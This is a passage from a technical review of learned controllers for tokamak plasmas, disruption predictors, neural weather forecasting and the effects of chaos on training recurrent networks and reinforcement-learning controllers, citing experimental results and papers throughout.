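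The controller is another network that takes in five profiles (electron density, electron temperature, rotation, safety factor and pressure), each at 33 points between the plasma's centre and edge. It sets the total power of the particle beams that heat the plasma and the triangularity of the plasma's upper half, which measures how D-shaped, rather than oval, its cross-section is. DIII-D's existing control system converts these two settings into coil currents and powers for eight separate beams.

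Seo and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning, with the predictor standing in for the tokamak. At each training step, the computer picked a recorded plasma state, the controller chose its two commands, and the predictor estimated the result. The reward was

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where k is a risk limit chosen in advance. With k = 0.5 and β_N = 2.3, the reward is 2.3 at T = 0.49 but −0.01 at T = 0.51. The controller thus gains from higher pressure only while the predicted risk stays below the limit. Above it, the reward still improves as the risk falls, so the controller has a direction to follow on both sides of the jump.

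### What happened at DIII-D

The experiments imitated ITER's planned conditions, with q₉₅ near 3 and little torque from the beams. Seo and colleagues describe two comparison shots under ordinary control and four under the learned controller:

| Shot | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Ordinary, target β_N = 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Ordinary, target β_N = 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
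| 193277 | Learned, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Learned, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| 193281 | Learned, k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end |
| 193282 | Learned, with added radio-frequency heating | Disruption after loss of current control |

The shot with k = 0.5 also sustained more pressure over time than the stable comparison shot. With k = 0.7, the controller pushed the pressure up harder at first, and the predicted risk then stayed around 0.7.

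The most cautious controller kept the predicted risk below 0.2 until 5 seconds by repeatedly cutting the beam power. When the risk rose again, the predictor gave about 300 milliseconds of warning, but the controller failed because the power was already at its lower limit. Engineers had set this limit to keep the plasma from dropping into a state that holds heat less well, but the controller had been trained without it. In the last shot, current control failed for reasons unrelated to the learned controller, which brought the predicted risk back down before the current became too low to sustain the plasma.

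Before the learned controller was in use, every shot of the session except the low-pressure one had disrupted. The comparison is encouraging, but it was not randomised, and four shots are too few to estimate a disruption rate. On 1,000 recorded plasma states, the controller lowered the estimated risk in 98.6% of the unstable cases, but the estimates came from the network that had trained the controller, so this evidence is not fully independent. The magnetic measurements, which showed no tearing in the successful shots, are stronger evidence.

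### Why learning worked here

DIII-D's records contain many instabilities, so the predictor had examples from both sides of the limit. Near the limit, similar plasmas sometimes tear and sometimes don't, but the average of their 0 and 1 labels is a probability, which the controller can act on without predicting the jump itself. In a later analysis, the risk score rose about 200 milliseconds before the tearing in shot 193273, leaving time to change the beams. Each training step looked only 25 milliseconds ahead from a recorded state, so the predictor's errors didn't compound as they do in a rollout.

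Finally, failure was affordable. The team could try three risk limits, lose a plasma with one of them and run the next shot.

It is less clear how much the reinforcement learning contributed. The ordinary controller held a fixed pressure and had no risk estimate, so the benefit could have come from the prediction itself or from how the learned controller used it. Seo and colleagues argue that a simple rule that only cuts beam power would sometimes increase the risk, since more power can reduce it in some plasmas. But a later DIII-D controller did well with simple rules in a different type of plasma. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, by Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, reports that the controller used more than 100 milliseconds of warning to aim microwave beams at the q = 2 surface before an island grew there. The plasma avoided the tearing that usually occurs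 in these conditions and kept a higher β_N.

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for aiming the microwave beams. When the predicted probability of tearing passes 10%, the software turns one microwave source to the q = 2 surface, and at 20% it adds another. It smooths the probability so that one bad reading doesn't move the beams. It also limits every command and sends none if an essential measurement is missing. The paper acknowledges that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action.

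### Moving a predictor to another machine

ITER can't collect its examples the way DIII-D did. Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could damage it irreversibly. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, give a limit of less than 1% of shots at full power. ITER will start with no disruption data, and its operators must then avoid producing any. It may also disrupt in new ways, for example because the fusion reactions themselves heat the plasma.

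A predictor might instead learn from other machines. Liu and colleagues trained one on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, without using any disruptions from J-TEXT, the smaller tokamak on which they tested it. The hit rate is the share of disruptive shots that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe shots that do.

| Training | Tested on | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
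| EAST, with pretraining | EAST | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| EAST, without pretraining | J-TEXT | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| EAST, with pretraining | J-TEXT | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| The same, plus simulated J-TEXT signals | J-TEXT | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| The same, with the simulated signals adapted | J-TEXT | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Pretraining on 18 million unlabelled segments of EAST data taught the network which magnetic signals go with which X-ray and other measurements. A physics code set up for J-TEXT generated the simulated signals. These were unrealistically clean, so Liu and colleagues gave them the frequency content of real EAST signals while keeping their original timing.

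They report that this raised accuracy from 50% to 57%. But 1,300 of the 1,596 J-TEXT shots were safe, so a predictor that never raised an alarm would be 81% accurate. The gap between the hit and false-alarm rates, a more informative measure, was 0.82 on EAST, 0.23 after the move to J-TEXT and 0.24 after the repair. The repair therefore mostly made the predictor raise fewer alarms, both correct and false, and hardly improved its ability to tell disruptive shots from safe ones.

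If a tenth of a machine's shots were heading for disruption and every correct alarm prevented one, a hit rate of 0.91 would still let 0.9% of all shots disrupt, just within ITER's limit. At a hit rate of 0.69, 3.1% of shots would disrupt, and false alarms would also interrupt nearly half of the healthy shots. For ITER, the predictor would also have to transfer in the other direction, from smaller machines to a much larger one.

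A few disruptions from the new machine may improve a predictor a great deal. Zhu and colleagues combined data from EAST, DIII-D and a compact American tokamak, Alcator C-Mod. They scored their predictor, as in the TipPFN tests, by how often it ranked a disruptive shot above a safe one. It scored 0.973 on EAST when trained with all the EAST training data, and 0.959 when trained with only 20 EAST disruptions, thousands of safe EAST shots and more than a thousand shots from the other two machines. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safe operation looks different on each machine, whereas disruptions have features in common. A predictor for a new machine would then need many safe shots from that machine, which operators can collect without damaging it, and a small number of disruptions, perhaps at low current.

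This doesn't work for every kind of disruption. On C-Mod, about 40% of the disruptive sequences looked much like safe ones. In most of these, molybdenum from the wall caused a collapse that developed within a few tens of milliseconds.

False alarms are also hard to count. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) reports that some alarms without a disruption came close to a real instability, and that counting them as correct lowered the false-alarm rate considerably. The problem grows once a controller acts on the alarms, because a correct alarm looks false if the controller prevents the disruption.

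### Learning to shut down at TCV

When a plasma is at risk of disrupting, operators want to reduce its current and energy first, but the shutdown itself can cause a disruption. One reason is the density limit, which operators track with the Greenwald fraction. This fraction is proportional to the density times the square of the plasma's minor radius, divided by the current. If the current halves before the density falls, the fraction doubles.

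Wang and colleagues designed shutdowns for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. They had 311 recorded shutdowns for training, but only five, all incomplete, from plasmas with the high pressure and density that a reactor needs. They therefore gave their model a physical structure. The stored energy W follows

dW/dt = heating − radiation − W/τ

where τ is the time the plasma takes to lose its heat. A fitted formula gives τ, and a network can correct it by at most 25%. Other networks estimate the radiation and the heating from the plasma's own current. With so little data, the equations do much of the work.

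The model simulates about 10,000 shutdowns per second on one graphics processor. The team used reinforcement learning on these simulations to find a schedule for the current, the beam power and the plasma's shape, and programmed it into the machine before each shot. The learned schedule stayed fixed during the shot, which makes it easier to inspect than a controller that reacts as the shot runs.

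Unoptimised shutdowns had disrupted at about 80,000 amperes, and the goal was to get below 40,000. An old software fault used up two of the team's nine shots. In another, the plasma drifted vertically into the wall. The plan would have been stable if the machine had followed it exactly, but Wang and colleagues found that a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall had made the vertical instability grow about ten times faster. They added random gap errors to the simulations, which led to a plan that kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, where it is more stable. A later shot had similar gap errors, but the instability did not increase as much.

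On the last day, all four shots ended below the goal. Two of them started at 170,000 amperes, 20% above the earlier shots, and the training data contained no shutdowns from such a plasma. In one of these two, part of the beam power failed and a tearing instability appeared that the model doesn't include. The plasma survived, though Wang and colleagues call this fortunate.

The paper urges caution about the statistics. The improvement in stored energy at the end was significant, but the improvement in current was significant only when the two debugging shots were excluded. The paper also notes that the learned schedules were simple, so an expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones. It says the model would need to include tearing and the build-up of impurities to be used for ITER. ITER will raise its performance gradually, so a model that is reliable 20% beyond its data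 could still be useful if engineers retrain it at every step.

### Experiments and simulations of 2026

Learned control of the magnetic coils began at TCV, where Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained one network to command all the coils (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists later demonstrations on DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U. Most of these controllers hold an existing plasma's shape or follow a planned change.

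Adishchev and colleagues trained a controller to build up a plasma in a simulation of EAST. Partway through, the plasma has to detach from the inner wall, an abrupt change that conventional systems handle by switching control laws. The controller could still earn a good reward without detaching the plasma, so they added a bonus for doing so. In 1,024 test scenarios, the plasma detached in 86% and was still detached at the end in 58%. For target currents above 300,000 amperes, only 28% lasted to the end. Adishchev and colleagues think many of the failed targets can't be reached without external heating. The simulator ended a run if the plasma lost its equilibrium or crossed a set limit, but the listed failures didn't include tearing, so these figures don't measure how well the controller would avoid tearing.

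*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a neural method for magnetic control that starts an early shutdown when the machine is running out of the magnetic flux that drives the plasma current. The demonstration worked in simulation and partly on the real TCV, where the current changed so quickly that the machine's independent disruption detector disabled hardware. The detector evidently couldn't distinguish a fast, deliberate shutdown from a disruption, so engineers will have to slow such shutdowns or adjust the detector to allow them.

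## Forecasting chaotic weather

Disruption predictors look a fraction of a second ahead. Weather forecasters look days ahead, which gives tiny errors time to ruin a forecast. The Lorenz system, the simple model of convection, shows this with only three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state circles one of two centres for a while, then crosses to the other, and the pattern never repeats. The variable x ranges from about −20 to 20. The Lyapunov exponent λ is about 0.906 per unit of time, so small errors double every 0.77 units on average.

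Suppose a forecaster knows these equations exactly but measures the state with an error of 0.001. The error reaches size 1 after ln(1000)/0.906 ≈ 7.6 time units. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold, to 0.000001, extends the forecast by only another 7.6 units. A forecast for 30 units ahead would need an initial error of about one part in a trillion.

This limit binds every forecaster, with or without a neural network. A learned model also has errors of its own. If its rates of change are wrong by ε, and the errors add up in the worst direction, the gap d between forecast and reality obeys

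dd/dt = λd + ε, so that d = (ε/λ)(e^(λt) − 1)

With an error of 0.001 in the rates, d reaches 1 after about 7.5 units even if the starting state is perfect. Better instruments can't extend the forecast beyond that point without a better model.

Better measurements help even less in the atmosphere, where small motions change faster than large ones. An error in a single thundercloud doubles much sooner than an error in the position of a whole storm system. Suppose that halving the starting error gains one day of forecast, halving it again gains half a day, the next halving a quarter, and so on. Then the total gain can never exceed two days. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) call this faster growth of smaller errors the "real" butterfly effect, and write that it limits how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. The Lorenz system lacks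 this effect because its small errors all grow at the same average rate.

Researchers often measure the useful length of a forecast in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is 1/λ, which is 1.1 time units for the Lorenz system. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting from a dynamical-systems viewpoint, considers about one Lyapunov time a good result. Claims of more than ten come from noise-free simulated data. To last ten Lyapunov times, a forecast has to start with an error about 22,000 times smaller than the largest error allowed at the end, and few real measurements are that accurate. The reported length also depends on how large an error the researcher accepts.

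### Why chaotic series are hard to train on

One way to train a network on a chaotic system is to run it forward for many steps in a long rollout, compare the result with the recorded data and adjust the weights by gradient descent. A recurrent network suits this task because it carries an internal state z from step to step, z(t+1) = F(z(t)). The training algorithm finds how an early state affects a late error by multiplying the slopes of F at all the steps in between. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average growth rate of this product, so for a chaotic network the gradient grows like e^(λT), where T is the length of the rollout. With the Lorenz system's exponent, the gradient grows by a factor of about 8,600 after 10 time units and 74 million after 20.

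Such a gradient is correct, but it is useless for predicting the effect of a weight change of ordinary size if a change of 0.00000001 is enough to move the end of the rollout across the attractor.

*On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) proved that in all the common types of recurrent network, gradients stay bounded if the network settles into a resting state or a cycle, and diverge if it is chaotic. Designers can keep the gradients bounded by restricting the network's weights, but then the network can't be chaotic. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) points out that a network has to be chaotic to reproduce a chaotic system. Reservoir computers avoid this dilemma because they train only their output weights.

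Mikhaeil and colleagues' remedy is to correct the network during training. Every τ steps, the algorithm replaces the network's internal state with one calculated from the recorded data. This puts the rollout back on the true path and breaks the chain of slopes. Between corrections the network runs freely, so it still has to learn how the system develops. They recommend an interval of

τ = ln 2/λ

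over which errors and gradients double on average. On the Lorenz system, correcting every 30 steps worked well, while 5 steps was too short for the network to learn the slower patterns and 200 was too long. The formula also gave about the right interval for temperatures recorded in the German city of Jena, after the researchers had removed trends and the yearly cycle and reduced the noise.

The method's success depends on the state from which each piece of the record starts, as well as on the timing. When Mikhaeil and colleagues cut the record into pieces of the right length but started each piece from zero, or from the network's own last state, the results were poor. The method also did much better than gradient clipping, the usual remedy, which shrinks any gradient that is too large. However, λ has to be estimated from the data beforehand, which is difficult with short or noisy records.

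### Accurate steps and a wrong climate

Forecasters cannot predict which of its two centres the Lorenz state will be circling after 100 time units, but they can easily predict that over a long run it will spend half its time around each, because the equations are symmetrical. Such averages are the system's long-run statistics. They relate to a forecast as climate relates to weather, and a model can get either the forecast or the statistics right while getting the other wrong.

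Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained networks on 10,000 points of the Lorenz system to predict a step of 0.01 time units. Their networks learned the rates of change well. One of them had an average error below 5% on 8,000 test points, yet its long runs traced a shape that looked different from the Lorenz attractor. The researchers then trained the same types of network to match the slopes of the true system as well as its values:

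| Network | Training target | Mismatch in long-run distribution | Error in Lyapunov exponents | Error in average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Values | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| Plain | Values and slopes | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Residual | Values | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| Residual | Values and slopes | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Fourier | Values | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
| Fourier | Values and slopes | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

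An approximation can be close to a function in value but far from it in slope. For example, an error of 0.001·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. The Lorenz system has three Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction, with true values of about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. The negative exponent describes how quickly a state that leaves the attractor returns to it. The networks trained on values alone got the positive exponent roughly right but the negative one badly wrong. Measuring how fast their forecasts diverge from the true trajectory would therefore have revealed little of the problem.

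The statistics stayed wrong even when Park and colleagues made the data more varied by including runs that started away from the attractor. A residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, did better. It had nearly the right distribution without any slope data, though its exponents were still wrong.

Park and colleagues also prove that matching values and slopes gives the right statistics under certain conditions, but the proof covers an idealised class of chaotic systems. The method also needs the true slopes at every training point. Researchers can calculate these if they have the equations, but weather stations don't record them. Sparse correction needs only the recorded data. Mikhaeil and colleagues judged it by long-run statistics, not by forecast error.

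### Forecasters trained on thousands of chaotic systems

Until recently, each chaotic system needed its own network. A pretrained forecaster can instead take measurements from a system that was not in its training data and predict how the series continues, without further training. One such model is Panda, which failed to predict the collapse of a food chain in the tests by Zhai and colleagues. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained the model on about 20,000 new chaotic systems, which they made by altering and combining 129 known ones. They tested it on 9,300 systems derived from 20 that they had kept out of training. Panda, which has 21 million weights, forecast these systems more accurately than general time-series models of similar or larger size.

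With the total amount of training data fixed, Panda's errors on new systems fell as the number of different training systems rose, even though this meant fewer runs per system.

Panda's advantage shrinks in long forecasts. Lai and colleagues measured how far the distribution of predicted states was from the true one, so lower scores are better. At 512 steps Panda scored 3.93, and Chronos, a general model that they had retrained on the same chaotic data, scored 4.72. At 2,048 steps the two were level, and at 3,584 Panda scored worse, at 6.39 against 6.05. On a second measure, which compares the frequencies in the series, Panda stayed ahead throughout. The scores varied so much between systems that differences of this size do little to predict which model will be better on any one system.

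Panda's forecasts eventually flatten towards the mean, which has the smallest squared error once the future is unpredictable. Chronos, trained with a different loss, instead fails by copying stretches of the series it has just read. *Context parroting* (2025) found that plain copying beats the pretrained forecasters it tested on chaotic systems. Copying works because a chaotic system often comes close to an earlier state and then follows nearly the same path for a while. But repeating a copied stretch makes the forecast periodic, which a chaotic series never is.

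*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) presents DynaMix, a model that combines several small recurrent networks. It has only about 10,000 weights and was trained on 34 systems using sparse correction. On 54 new systems, it reproduced the long-run statistics over 10,000 steps better than every other pretrained model compared, including Panda and several versions of Chronos. Over ten steps, it was about as accurate as the best of them. This suggests that training method matters more than network size for long-run behaviour, although DynaMix also differs from the other models in design.

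Other results are harder to compare because each paper tests its own method with its own choice of systems and error measure. In *Noise Titration* (2026), the outputs of many pretrained forecasters drifted to useless values on chaotic tests, while the paper's own model had errors 10 to 100 times smaller. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) describes a method that requires no training. Its forecasts stayed valid for slightly more than one Lyapunov time on average over 135 systems, and it beat the trained models in the paper's comparison. *ChaosNexus* (2025) reports that a model pretrained on artificial chaotic systems forecast weather better than models tuned on up to 473,000 samples of the weather data.

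### Learned weather models

The neural networks that forecasters now use for global weather are trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather over several decades that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts the state a fixed time later, often 6 to 24 hours. A rollout, which feeds each prediction back in as the next input, extends the forecast to ten days or more. Most of these models still depend on a physics-based system to turn scattered observations into a starting state.

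*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that learned models beat the best physics-based models on common error measures up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. The first successful learned models gave a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared or absolute error. Such forecasts place weather systems accurately but are too smooth. For example, if a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 30 m/s in the town it hits and 10 m/s in the other, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 20 m/s for both, even though neither town will have that wind speed.

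Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represent different possible outcomes. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model and turns random noise into a weather state, much as a diffusion policy turns noise into a robot's action. Others learn with the continuous ranked probability score,

average of |X − x| − ½ · average of |X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and x is what happened. Lower is better. A forecast of 20 m/s for one of the towns scores 10 whichever way the storm goes. A forecast that gives 10 and 30 m/s equal chances also has an average error of 10, but its draws differ by 10 on average, so it scores 10 − 5 = 5. Training therefore no longer favours the blurred compromise.

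### Record heat, cold and wind

Researchers still dispute whether learned models can forecast weather more extreme than their training data. Zhang and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), compared three learned models that each produce a single forecast with the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. The learned models predicted too few heat, cold and wind records and underestimated how extreme they would be. The shortfall was larger when a record was broken by a wider margin, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models can't extrapolate to unprecedented weather.

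Van Velthoven and colleagues object that even a perfect forecast of the mean would fail this test. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with mean 38 degrees and standard deviation 2, and the record is 40. There is a 16% chance of breaking the record, and the temperature averages 41.1 degrees on days that do. A perfect forecast of the mean therefore looks 3.1 degrees too cold on record days. On days above 42 degrees it looks 4.7 degrees too cold, so the error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast is perfect.

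Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, add that the physics-based forecast in such comparisons is a single simulated future, which isn't smoothed and so does better on days chosen because something extreme happened. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to each single forecast before comparing them. After this correction, two of the learned models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

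Ensembles allow a more direct test because they give a probability that a record will occur. Wessel and colleagues examined temperatures over land in 2022 and counted a record when a place exceeded its highest 1979–2017 temperature for that month and hour. In the table, "corrected" refers to a standard statistical adjustment of ECMWF's ensemble. The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

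| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed per record forecast | Improvement over ECMWF in predicting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen (GenCast) | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The correction alone stopped most records from falling outside the ensemble, but it did so by forecasting too many records. The learned ensembles forecast about the right number. Their advantage shrank from about 30% at 12 hours to between 14% and 18% at five days.

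Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold step by step beyond the local records of 1979–2021. The four learned ensembles they tested beat ECMWF's for heat and cold at almost every threshold and forecast length. For wind, their advantage faded at higher thresholds and longer forecast lengths. ECMWF's ensemble predicted too many of the most extreme heat records in these tests, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few records overall. The two papers used different thresholds and checked the forecasts mainly against different data, ERA5 in one and ECMWF's own starting states in the other. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that changing the reference data can reverse the ranking of single-forecast models, which may partly explain why earlier studies disagree. Both papers tested the ensembles on a single year, 2022.

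Forecasting a local record is also an easier test than forecasting a storm stronger than any in the training data. Heat that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a network trained on many such days elsewhere may not have to extrapolate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which learned models drew on dynamically similar events in other regions. They also list the inability to forecast "gray swans", extremes without precedent in the data, among the known failures of these models. The record tests don't contradict this for storms, because they covered only land, and Van Velthoven and colleagues used a grid with points about 170 km apart at the equator, which is too coarse to show the core of a hurricane.

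### Do tiny errors grow fast enough?

Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather, an early learned model, lacks the butterfly effect, and in 2026 they found the same fault in models of several other designs, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues recount. In a physics-based model, the smallest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The learned models are still chaotic, but they lack this very fast growth at small scales. Their disturbances grow exponentially at one modest rate, whatever their size, as in the three-variable Lorenz system.

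Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour network, small disturbances grew much as they do in a physics-based model, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Part of this loss may come from accumulated errors, since the 1-hour network feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often.

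They also used a larger Lorenz system, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, where they could choose which variables to give the network. A network trained on all the variables at the shortest time step showed rapid, butterfly-like growth of small differences. One trained on only the slow variables, with steps ten times as long, didn't show this growth, and its Lyapunov exponent was about eight times too small, yet it forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately. All the networks had the same design and were trained with squared error, so blurring can't be the main reason for the missing butterfly effect.

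A less faithful model can give better forecasts because it leaves out the fast variables. A model that simulates every fast variable also amplifies every error in them, and these errors spread to the slow variables. A network that isn't given the fast variables can learn their average effect on the slow ones without picking up these errors. The atmosphere is still no more predictable, and the network is a bad guide to the limit of predictability because its errors grow so slowly that ever better measurements would seem to keep adding days to a forecast.

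The same omission lets networks run backwards in time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict yesterday's weather from today's, and its results were useful for 6.5 days into the past. The matching forecast network was useful for 9.1 days into the future. A physics-based simulation run backwards breaks down quickly because friction and mixing erase information about earlier states.

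Chen and colleagues tested four newer ensemble models on forecasts from a single date in June 2021. In all four, the differences between ensemble members spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should. But the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. The clearest case was NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned parts. At a scale of about 400 km, the variance of the winds across its members started more than ten times smaller than in the physics-based ensemble and remained smaller. The other three models started with about the right spread at that scale, so there was little growth left to test.

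This fault may matter little for forecasts of a few days, because today's measurement errors are not tiny, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that larger disturbances grow in learned models much as they do in physics-based ones. They worry more about seasonal forecasts and climate simulations, and they ask whether the missing small scales also contribute to the failures on unprecedented storms.

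### Manipulated observations

A learned model that responds weakly to tiny random errors can still respond strongly to tiny errors chosen to change its forecast. Suppose the input has a million numbers and only one combination of them, or one direction in the input space, affects a town's forecast. A random error spreads over all million directions, so only about a thousandth of its size falls along the one that matters. An error entirely along that direction has about the same effect as a random error a thousand times larger.

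Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, tested whether somebody could exploit this in GenCast. They report that altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, a smaller share than one polar-orbiting satellite supplies, could produce false forecasts of extreme wind, heat or rain at chosen places two days later. Similar changes hid real disasters, including a hurricane and a heat wave, from forecasts made two and a half days ahead. The changes were no larger than the usual noise in the data. Even a statistical test based on the exact normal noise level, which no weather centre knows, would have detected at most about 3% of them.

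The experiment assumed that the attacker had a full copy of the model and could tamper with its input. It altered the finished input grid, but a real attacker would have to get false readings through the checks and blending with other data that produce that grid. The researchers argue that a compromised satellite could have at least this much influence. They tested only GenCast, so the results don't show how well a physics-based model would withstand the same changes.

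Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of learned weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. Agreement within an ensemble is also weaker support for a warning than it looks. GenCast's ensemble members all start from the same observations, so if someone has tampered with them, the members can all forecast a storm that isn't coming or miss one that is. A second forecast helps only if it uses different observations or a model that responds differently to the altered ones.

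## Chaos in training and in trained walking controllers

Unlike a weather forecaster, a controller acts on its system at every step, so it can remove chaos or create it. For example, a simulated two-legged robot isn't chaotic while its motors are off, but its motion can become chaotic once a trained controller makes it walk. Chaos can also make such a controller harder to train.

### Returns and discounting

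Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to earn rewards. If r(t) is the reward at step t, such as the robot's walking speed, training adjusts the controller's weights θ to raise the return

J(θ) = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. Policy gradient methods use trial runs to estimate the slope of J with respect to each weight, then move the weights a small step in the direction that increases J. This works only if a small step changes the return by a small and roughly proportional amount.

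### Why the return becomes jagged

If one weight in a chaotic closed loop changes by a tiny amount δ, the new run separates from the old one roughly as δ·e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent per step. Discounting multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, which is e^(−ct) with c = −ln γ. The change in the discounted reward at step t is therefore about δ·e^((λ−c)t).

If λ is below c, these changes shrink from step to step and add up to a fixed multiple of δ. If λ is above c, they grow until the two runs are as far apart as the attractor allows. This takes ln(1/δ)/λ steps, with δ measured in units of the attractor's size. After that, the runs are unrelated, and only discounting limits the difference in return. The discount at that point is γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ), which equals δ^(c/λ).

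Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, proved a theorem of this form. It assumes that the controller is deterministic, that the state stays within a bounded set, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the controller are all locally Lipschitz. The gap between two nearby runs must also never exceed a constant times its initial size times e^(λt). If λ is greater than −ln γ, then for weights θ′ close to θ

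|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C·|θ′ − θ|^α, where α = −ln γ/λ

Such a function is Hölder continuous with exponent α. At α = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition, which keeps the slope bounded. When α is below 1, the slope may be infinite or may not exist. When λ is less than −ln γ, the slope stays bounded, so the function is smooth enough for gradient methods.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is 0.01005/0.1, or about 0.1. Making a weight change 1,000 times smaller then roughly halves the bound, since 1,000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.5. If the return were smooth, the smaller change would have 1,000 times less effect. The bound only halves because the smaller change takes ln(1,000)/0.1 ≈ 69 more steps to grow to full size, and discounting halves a reward over 69 steps. The designer could restore smoothness by lowering γ below 0.905, but at γ = 0.9 a reward 30 steps ahead counts for only 4% of its value, so the controller would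 learn to ignore most of the consequences of its commands.

The theorem limits how much the return can change, and the actual change may be smaller. If every state earns the same reward, the return is constant however chaotic the motion is. But a simple example shows that the bound can't be much lower in general. Let x grow by 10% per step until it reaches 1, where it stays, and let each step earn a reward of −x. Starting at exactly 0 gives a return of 0. With γ = 0.99, starting at 0.001 gives a return of about −54, and starting at 0.000001 gives about −26. This system isn't chaotic, but its unstable resting state at 0 is enough to make the exponent positive. A controller whose commands were off by a millionth would push x away from 0 in much the same way.

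Wang and colleagues drew a network's weights at random, then varied them slightly along a line and measured the return. For an inverted pendulum, which isn't chaotic, the return was almost linear. For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it was almost linear at γ = 0.8, rough at 0.9 and jagged at 0.99. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated α at 0.43 with γ = 0.9. These networks were untrained, so the results describe the start of training.

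In a smooth simulator, the total reward from a run of limited length always has a slope with respect to the weights. But with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a weight change can affect the hundredth discounted reward about 8,000 times as strongly as the first. The slope therefore predicts the effect of only very small weight changes, as with recurrent networks trained on chaotic series.

### What random commands smooth out

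Reinforcement learning still succeeds on many chaotic tasks, probably in large part because of randomness. When commands are continuous, the controller usually draws each one from a bell curve, as *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) explains. Training then improves the average return over the bell curve instead of the return of a single command. Policy gradient methods compare the results of randomly varied commands, like the zeroth-order estimate in the cube-pushing example, so they don't need the exact slope.

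Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that this averaging follows the equation for the spread of heat, with σ², the square of the bell curve's width, in place of time. The return becomes smoother as σ grows, just as an uneven temperature profile becomes smoother with time. A ripple sin(ka) in the return, where a is the command, shrinks by the factor e^(−k²σ²/2), so fine ripples (large k) disappear first.

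Suppose the return has a fine ripple with k = 100 on top of a broad hill with k = 2 that leads to the best command. The table shows how much of each remains at the four noise widths the 2024 paper tested on the hopper, which had to learn to stand. The last column gives the results of those tests.

| Noise width σ | Fine ripple left | Broad hill left | Hopper training |
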